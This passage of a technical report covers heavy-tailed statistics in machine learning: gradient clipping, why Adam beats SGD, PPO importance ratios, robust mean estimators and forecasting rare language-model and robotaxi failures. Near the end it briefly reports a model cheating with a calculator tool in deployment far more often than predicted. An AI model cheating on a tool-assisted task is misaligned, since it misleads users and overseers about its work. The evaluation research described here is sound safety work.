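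Convex losses permit faster rates. For clipped SGD on smooth convex losses, *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* proves that the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks as n^(−(α−1)/α) with high probability, which is n^(−1/3) at α = 1.5.

### Guarantees for a single run

A guarantee about the average result across training runs still allows a few very bad runs. Cutkosky and Mehta argue that such a guarantee isn't enough when training is expensive, because a developer pays for only one run and needs it to succeed.

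A high-probability bound can be much tighter than one derived from a bound on the average when the acceptable risk is small. Hübler and colleagues bound the average gradient length by 6 units, where a unit is √(ΔL/K), for normalisation with the best batch sizes. This alone guarantees only that at most one run in a million exceeds 6 million units. Their high-probability theorem gives a bound of (11 + 30 · log(1/δ)) units, or about 426 units at the same risk, δ = 10⁻⁶. The proof works because it tracks the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which lies between −1 and 1 even when the gradients are heavy-tailed.

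An attempt to extend the theorem to normalisation with momentum failed. In 100,000 short simulated runs with a noise tail index of 2.5, the worst runs with momentum were much further from the median run than the worst runs without it.

Newer upper bounds grow more slowly as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. *Sharp High-Probability Statistical Rates for Heavy-Tailed Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves upper bounds that match the order of previously known lower bounds. For general convex losses, δ appears only in a separate term proportional to log(3/δ)^(1−1/p). At p = 1.5, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million increases that term by about 38%.

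### Why theory and practice use different thresholds

If the p-th moment of the gradient's length is at most G^p, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues show that clipping at τ leaves

mean squared length ≤ G^p · τ^(2−p) and bias ≤ G^p · τ^(−(p−1))

At p = 1.5, quadrupling the threshold halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the mean square. For an average of n clipped gradients, the squared bias and the variance balance when τ is about G · n^(1/p). The largest of n draws from a power law with index p grows at the same rate, so the best threshold clips only a handful of gradients.

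Proofs for SGD therefore typically let the clipping threshold grow during training, for example like t^(1/(3p−2)) at step t. At p = 1.5, it would grow a hundredfold over 100,000 steps. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) notes that a high-probability result for clipping alone requires thresholds that also depend on δ and the starting gap Δ.

In practice, developers usually set the clipping threshold to a small constant such as 0.25. Hübler and colleagues tuned clipped SGD for an LSTM, an older kind of language model, on two collections of English text, and the best thresholds were 0.25 and 0.15. The share of clipped steps rose to 100% during training, at which point clipping is the same as normalisation. Normalised SGD reached a similar training loss and has one fewer setting to tune.

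These experiments suggest that small thresholds work by making nearly all steps the same length, rather than by removing a few outliers, which is the explanation in the proofs.

### Why Adam beats plain descent on language models

Adam trains language models much faster than SGD, but not models for many image tasks. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues attributed part of this difference to heavy-tailed gradient noise, which they observed in the language model BERT but not in an image network. Clipping the whole gradient made SGD faster on BERT, but it was still far behind Adam. Clipping each coordinate separately came close to Adam on a smaller language model. Their method, ACClip, which adjusts each weight's clipping threshold during training, beat Adam on all three sizes of BERT. On the largest, its validation loss was 1.413, compared with 1.432 for Adam.

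Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether gradient noise causes Adam's advantage over SGD. They removed the noise by increasing the batch size until every step used essentially all the training data, tuning the step size separately for each batch size. On three language tasks, the gap between SGD and Adam stayed the same or grew, whereas it should have disappeared if noise were the cause. Larger batches helped Adam make more progress per step but barely helped SGD.

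With small batches, sign descent often did worse than SGD, but with the full dataset in each batch, it closed most of the gap to Adam. Normalisation helped less. The sign descent result offers another explanation for why coordinate-wise clipping works, since clipping is the same as sign descent whenever every gradient entry exceeds its threshold.

Training on all the data at every step takes so much computation that these experiments covered only the beginning of training. They were also limited to a constant step size. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues show that Adam's advantage doesn't depend on noise, but they don't rule out that heavy-tailed noise affects training with small batches.

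Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, propose rare tokens as a cause. In a simplified model, each token k has its own weight w_k and the loss ½w_k², and the total loss weights each token by its frequency π_k. Gradient descent then gives

w_k after t steps = (1 − ηπ_k)^t · w_k at the start

Suppose the most common token makes up 7% of the text and a rare one makes up one in a million tokens. With gradient descent at η = 1/0.07, the common token's weight reaches its minimum in one step, while the rare token's weight takes about 48,500 steps to get halfway. A much larger η would make the common token's weight diverge. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed because a token's frequency doesn't affect the sign of its gradient.

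Slow learning of rare tokens matters because together they make up much of the text. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the tokens outside the top 100 account for about 55% of the text.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues found that when training GPT-2 Small, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on tokens in every frequency group. They then reproduced this pattern with images by adding about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST, with five examples each, so that these classes made up half the data. Full-batch gradient descent learned almost nothing about that half, while Adam learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

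The image experiment is strong evidence because it changes the class frequencies directly. The paper doesn't claim that rare classes are the only cause, and it notes that gradient descent can learn them quickly if the examples are nearly orthogonal. Still, the two sets of experiments make heavy-tailed noise an unlikely main explanation for Adam's advantage. The noise may partly come from rare tokens, because most batches don't contain them.

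### Heavy tails in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the gradient also depends on rewards and on how the policy has changed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, reuses outputs from a slightly older policy. It multiplies each gradient by the advantage A, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and by the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(action) / π_old(action)

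Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, studied how advantages and probability ratios affect gradient tails on eight simulated robot-control tasks. They measured tail weight mainly by kurtosis, which can show a trend but not a tail index. When the data came from the current policy, large negative advantages made the gradients heavier-tailed during training. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the effect. When the policy had moved away from the one that produced the data, the ratios made the tails heavier still.

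A small change in the policy is enough to give the ratio a power-law tail. If the old and new policies are Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations s_old and s_new, and s_new is larger, the tail index of ρ is

α = s_new² / (s_new² − s_old²)

Increasing the standard deviation by 10% gives α ≈ 5.8, and increasing it by 41% gives α ≈ 2, where the variance is infinite. If the new policy is narrower than the old one, the ratio is bounded.

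PPO limits the ratio by maximising the mean of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A )

where clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) keeps ρ between the two limits. With c = 0.2 and A = 1, the gradient vanishes once ρ exceeds 1.2. With A = −1 and ρ = 10, however, the minimum is −10 and the gradient keeps its full size. The formula therefore doesn't limit large ratios on actions with negative advantages, which is where Garg and colleagues found the outliers. PPO implementations usually clip the whole gradient as well.

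Garg and colleagues replaced PPO's three clipping rules with a geometric median of means, which splits the batch into groups, averages the gradients in each, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to those averages. For group averages of 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 250, the result is 1.1, while the ordinary mean is about 51. The method nearly matched PPO's performance, which suggests that the clipping rules help mainly by controlling outliers. Like clipping, it can discard a rare but real signal.

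The ratios are harder to control in language models, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) argues that even small shifts per token make these products extremely heavy-tailed. A rough calculation supports this. If the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the ratios are independent, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is approximately lognormal with σ² = 2.5.

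The effective sample size measures how much information such weighting loses. For N answers with weights w, it is (Σw)²/(N · Σw²), the number of unweighted answers that would be equally informative, as a fraction of N. It is exactly 1 for answers from the current policy. *PipelineRL* (2025) warns that small values mean high-variance gradients and possibly unstable training. In the example, the value is about e^(−2.5), or 0.08, so 1,000 answers are as informative as about 80 unweighted ones. With 4,000 tokens it would be e^(−10), and a single answer would often dominate the batch.

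This matters for systems that generate answers with an older copy of the model while training continues. *TETPO* reports that such systems can be two to three times as fast. One remedy is to raise every weight to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 would increase the effective sample size in the 1,000-token example to about 0.54, but would only partly correct for the difference between the policies.

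Many language-model developers instead limit the ratio token by token. According to *EPIC* (2026), GRPO, a variant of PPO, replaces the learned estimate of expected reward with a comparison among a group of answers, and DAPO uses different upper and lower clipping limits. GRPO in its usual form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so with 16 answers no advantage can exceed about 4. This removes heavy tails from the advantages, but the ratios can still have them.

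*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in common language-model settings, clipping the importance ratio keeps training stable, and the ratio correction itself is unnecessary. It also reports that clipping the ratio gives no protection when every answer comes from the current policy, because the ratio is then always 1.

### Choosing a threshold

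Since the theoretical thresholds depend on unknown quantities, a developer has to start from measurements. A reasonable first step is to record the length of the unclipped gradient over a stable stretch of training and set the threshold near the 99th percentile, which leaves ordinary steps unchanged. The developer can then compare this threshold with much lower ones, which worked best in the experiments of Hübler and colleagues.

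If the loss jumps after steps with unusually large gradients and clipping rarely acts, the threshold is probably too high. If clipping acts on nearly every step, it amounts to normalisation, and only the product of the step size η and the threshold τ matters. Halving the threshold then has the same effect as halving the step size, so there is no reason to tune them separately.

Either noise or clipping bias can make the loss stop falling. If a smaller step size lowers the loss further, noise was probably the cause. If that doesn't help but a higher clipping threshold does, clipping bias is more likely. In the earlier example where training stopped at θ ≈ 0.9, raising the threshold from 10 to 50 moves the stopping point to about 0.5.

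One can also measure the bias directly by freezing the weights, computing several thousand batch gradients, and comparing their average with the average of the clipped versions. If the clipped average is shorter but has the same direction, a larger step size makes up for it. A different direction means clipping is suppressing part of the signal. For the gradient that is 100 once in 100 steps, 10,000 samples give the unclipped mean to within about 0.1, but heavier tails require more samples. Tracking the loss separately for rare classes or tokens helps find the signals that clipping is most likely to suppress.

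The right clipping threshold can change during training. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found that BERT's gradient noise became more concentrated as training went on, so their algorithm, ACClip, sets its thresholds from a running average of recent gradient sizes. In reinforcement learning, the share of clipped ratios and the effective sample size are also worth recording. If no ratio reaches its limit, ratio clipping has no effect, and only a limit on the gradient itself will stop an extreme advantage from causing an extreme step.

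## Estimating average error and rare failures

The expected harm from one use of a system is its failure rate multiplied by the average harm of a failure. Testers often report only the failure rate. When harms are heavy-tailed, the average harm is much harder to measure, because much of it can come from failures too rare to appear in a test. The sample average also converges slowly. At a tail index of 1.5, halving its error takes eight times as much data, instead of the usual four.

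### The share of harm from the worst failures

Suppose the harm of a failure is Pareto with minimum 1 and α > 1. The average harm is α/(α − 1), and failures above a level t account for a share t^(1−α) of it. A fraction t^(−α) of failures exceed t, so the worst fraction q of failures causes a share

q^(1 − 1/α)

of the total harm.

| Harm of a failure | Average harm | Share from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 0.01% |
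|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 4.6% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 43% |

If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, one with α = 1.1 has more than five times the expected harm of one with α = 2.

A test would usually understate this difference. At α = 1.1, the true average harm is 11, but the average over 100 observed failures is typically about 5, and over 10,000 failures about 7. The rest of the true average comes from failures larger than any in a typical sample. For α ≤ 1, as in several of the cyber-loss estimates above, the observed average keeps rising with the number of failures until harms reach some physical limit.

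### Averages that resist extreme values

If the variance σ² is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plain average of n independent values lies within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that this is essentially the best guarantee for the plain average without further assumptions. For Gaussian data, the error bound grows only like √log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) points out that the plain average has the best possible worst-case mean squared error, so its weakness appears only in rare, large errors.

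Other estimators achieve the √log(1/δ) growth for every distribution with finite variance. One is median-of-means, a version of which appeared above as a replacement for PPO's clipping rules. It works as follows.

1. Choose the acceptable risk δ and split the data at random into k = 8 · log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up. For δ = 0.001, k is 56.
2. Average each block.
3. Report the median of the block averages.

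By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has at least a 3/4 chance of lying within two of its standard errors of the true mean. The median of the k block averages can lie further away only if at least half of them do, and the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8).

Catoni's estimator changes the equation that defines the average. The plain average is the y for which the differences Yᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni instead solves

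Σ ψ(s · (Yᵢ − y)) = 0, with ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(x) = −ψ(−x) for x < 0

where s is a scale that depends on n, δ and σ. An observation 1,000 scaled units above y then counts as only about 13. The trimmed mean limits extremes more directly. In the version Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, half the data sets a lower and an upper cutoff, and the estimator clips the other half to those cutoffs before averaging. It also tolerates some deliberately corrupted data.

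The table gives the guaranteed maximum error in units of σ/√n, where n counts all the data.

| Estimator | 99% confidence | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Gaussian data | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Plain average, any finite variance | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Median-of-means | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| Catoni, large n | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 33 | 38 | 51 |

At 99% confidence, median-of-means and the trimmed mean have weaker guarantees than the plain average. Their proofs use loose constants, so typical errors are smaller than these bounds, but the reason to use these methods is their guarantees at very high confidence levels. Catoni's estimator has the strongest guarantee, but it requires knowing the variance or a good upper bound on it.

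All three methods also need δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no single estimator can achieve the √log(1/δ) growth at widely different confidence levels for every distribution with finite variance. If the third moment is finite, median-of-means with a number of blocks proportional to √n achieves this growth for a wide range of levels.

None of these methods removes the slow convergence that infinite variance causes. If only moments up to some order p between 1 and 2 are finite, the error of median-of-means is at most a constant times

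(log(1/δ) / n)^(1 − 1/p)

and no estimator can guarantee a better rate in n. The benefit is protection against bad luck. At p = 1.5, going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence multiplies this bound by about 1.4, whereas the corresponding bound for the plain average grows about 460-fold. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends Catoni's method to the same case.

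### When the extremes are the harm

Suppose one interaction in 5,000 causes a harm of 1,000,000 and the rest cause none, so the average harm is 200. A test of 10,000 interactions includes about two harmful ones. If median-of-means splits the test data into 56 blocks, nearly every block average is zero, so it returns zero. The trimmed mean also returns zero because both its cutoffs are zero. Neither result violates the guarantee, which allows an error of about 2,100 for median-of-means at 99.9% confidence. The plain average is also unreliable here, but it is correct on average.

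Limiting extremes is reasonable when they are recording faults, or when large positive and negative errors cancel. When they are real harms, it is better to average the ordinary harms and estimate the contribution of the large ones separately. If a fraction p of failures exceeds a threshold u and the tail above u is Pareto, that contribution is

p · u · α/(α − 1)

If 2% of failures have harm above 100 and the tail is Pareto with index α, those failures contribute 6 to the average harm at α = 1.5 and 22 at α = 1.1. An estimate of α = 1.3 from 100 failures above the threshold has a standard error of about 0.13, so the data can't exclude either value. The estimate of this contribution is therefore a range that spans a factor of almost four.

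### Quantiles, tail averages and extrapolation

Risk managers often use measures of the tail instead of the mean. The 99% quantile, or value at risk, is the level that 1% of harms exceed. The tail average, also known as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, is the mean of the harms above that level. For a standard Gaussian, the tail average at 99% is only 15% above the quantile. For a Pareto distribution, it is α/(α − 1) times the quantile, or three times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 1.1.

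A quantile exists even when the mean is infinite, and it is easier to estimate than the tail average. With 10,000 harms and α = 1.5, the 99% quantile has a standard error of about 7%, while the tail average uses only the 100 largest harms, whose variance is infinite. But a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the harms beyond it are. A change that halved most harms but made the worst 0.5% ten times as large would halve the 99% quantile.

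For levels beyond the data, analysts extrapolate with the generalised Pareto distribution. If a fraction p of harms exceeds u, the fitted level that a smaller fraction q exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ) · ((p/q)^ξ − 1)

where σ is now the fitted scale and ξ the shape. Suppose 1% of 10,000 harms exceed 50, and the fit gives σ = 25 and ξ = 0.2. The one-in-a-million level is then about 710. With only 100 values above the threshold, however, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. Those limits put the level at about 240 and 3,300, even with σ held fixed.

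*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make forecasts of rare failures more reliable by changing the agents themselves. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part, used to fit an extreme-value forecast, and a large part that stands in for deployment. It then trains the agents so that the forecast from the small part is accurate for the large part.

### After n trials without a failure

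After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

If a model answers 100,000 test queries without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail 30,000 times daily. To show with 95% confidence that fatal crashes occur less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet of cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

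The 3/n rule assumes independent trials from the same distribution as deployment. Ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts provide less information about new prompts than one run on each of 10,000. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume to predict the number of failures. The models' relative failure rates changed when it counted gibberish and failures to refuse as well as harmful answers. A bound on the failure rate limits expected harm only if the harm from a single failure has a known maximum.

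### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

A query that produces no harmful answer in one attempt may still produce one in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to extract more information from a small test. For each query they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

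ψ = −log(−log p)

One method is to assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, so the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score increases. Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. Between these two levels, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the highest elicitation probability would be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000.

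Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They compared the results with a baseline that fits a Gaussian to all the scores.

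| Measure | Tail fit | Gaussian fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more than a factor of 50. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. The error may have been smaller partly because 100 to 500 samples per query can't measure very small probabilities, so the quantities in this test covered a narrower range.

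They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment is harmful. This chance can be high even if no query is dangerous on its own. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000.

These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, with queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a similar approach reliably forecasts the worst query. It used 30% of its 7,725 queries for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and the test involved little extrapolation.

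Splitting methods divide a rare event into a series of more likely stages, estimate the chance of passing each stage given that the previous one was passed, and multiply these chances. For example, nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this to transformers with one to four layers and events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Searching for inputs that trigger the event often found none, which gave an estimate of zero. Splitting on the model's internal activations avoided many of these zeros and usually had a smaller bias than the strongest existing method. But the existing method's errors tended to be overestimates, so it could still score better when the comparison penalised underestimates heavily.

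*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses splitting and defines the levels by how severe an output is. The resulting failure probability is meaningful only relative to a stated distribution of prompts.

### When success rates differ between problems

A heavy tail can arise without any extreme measurement, for example when a model attempts many problems repeatedly. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Yet the average of this failure probability over many problems often falls like a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found both patterns when Pythia language models attempted 128 competition-mathematics problems (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025).

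The explanation is that some problems have very small success rates. If the density of p across problems behaves like C · p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate after k attempts is about

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies this density near zero. At b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the failure rate. In this report's terminology, the heavy-tailed quantity is the number of attempts until the first success, which has tail index b and an infinite mean when b ≤ 1. The paper instead calls the distribution of success rates heavy-tailed, although success rates are bounded.

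The same calculation applies to reliability. Suppose the success rate p varies across tasks with density 9p^8, which has a mean of 90%. The chance that all k runs on a random task succeed is 9/(9 + k), or 8.3% for k = 100. If every task had a 90% success rate, this chance would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) derives such power laws for the whole Beta family, covering both the chance that all runs succeed and the chance that all runs fail.

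Schaeffer and colleagues forecast success at large k by fitting a distribution to the per-problem success rates and calculating the curve from it. On synthetic data, this method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) develops such forecasts further.

But the forecast depends on the assumed family of distributions. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates. Two distributions can share these moments but give very different failure rates beyond n attempts. Adding problems doesn't help, no matter how many are added.

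They measured the resulting uncertainty on public data with 10,000 attempts per problem by calculating which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the results of 16 attempts per problem. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, the highest compatible rate was about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3%. On school arithmetic, under one convention for estimating the success rates, a fitted Beta distribution underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. A developer who cares about large k should therefore use part of the budget for many attempts at the hardest problems.

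### Rare events in driving

The safety engineer Philip Koopman uses a similar argument against testing cars by driving them and fixing whatever goes wrong. Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion test miles, the first car has met every kind about ten times, and its developers can fix them all. The second has met only about 1% of its kinds, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

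The failure rate before the fixes is the same in both cases, but a developer can tell them apart from the test log. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises. Nearly all of the first car's surprises are repeats, while the second car meets about 990 kinds exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the rate of surprises from kinds not yet seen is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the miles driven. For the second car this is 0.99 per million miles, so fixing the known problems would barely reduce its failure rate.

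In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng attribute the difficulty to the combination of rare critical events and the huge number of variables that describe a traffic scene. According to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (2023), which Liu directs, test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to encounter such events repeatedly.

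University of Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that simulated traffic, with virtual vehicles trained on dangerous encounters, makes testing thousands of times faster. Recovering a real-world failure rate from such a test requires weighting each failure by the inverse of how much more often the test produces it. If the test makes a dangerous lane change 1,000 times as common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weights can themselves be heavy-tailed when the simulation makes some event rarer than it is in real traffic. An event missing from the simulation can't contribute to the estimate, so the speed-up helps with known dangers but not with the unseen kinds Koopman describes.

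University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reported a 90% improvement in safety performance from simulation data that included more near misses. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide more data. However, they predict crashes only if both have the same causes. The result also comes from a test facility.

Robotaxis have had trouble with school buses, which are too common to count as edge cases (Tech Brew, 2026). Human backup doesn't always help. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that improperly passed a stopped school bus in January 2026, and he attributes the incident to a remote assistant.

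### When deployment differs from testing

Every method so far assumes that deployment resembles the test. The best evidence on what happens when it doesn't comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next answer, and counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they measured the same rates in real use.

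Across 60 predictions for three releases, the logarithms of predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most predictions were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the predicted rate of a form of cheating with a calculator tool. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real tools, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

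The correlation is high partly because the rates differ so much between kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate was unchanged from the previous model, but it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

The study also couldn't test for very rare events, because its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, the level that the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations. Jones and colleagues studied rarer events but kept the distribution of queries fixed. Before a large release, a developer needs a forecast of one-in-a-million events under changed conditions, and neither study tests such a forecast.

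Forecasts that assume a light tail can be more sensitive to changes in the errors after testing than forecasts that assume a heavy one. If all errors become 20% larger than in testing, a level that was exceeded once in a million cases is exceeded about 37 times as often under a Gaussian, but only 1.3 times as often under a power law with α = 1.5. A change in the mix of cases can matter more. If a dangerous kind of query rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 because users share it, failures from it become 100 times as common, regardless of how heavy the tail is.

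Deployment can also make failures coincide. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, describes a power cut in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars at once and blocked traffic across the city. You can't predict this from a failure rate per car measured on a few cars at a time. If 1,000 cars each stall independently with probability 0.001, more than ten stalling together is very unlikely. But if a shared cause can stall them, most of them can stop at once even when the average rate per car is the same.

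Measurement after release can catch some of these errors. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic and refitting the forecast as queries arrive. This would reveal a gradual change in what users ask but give little warning of a sudden one.
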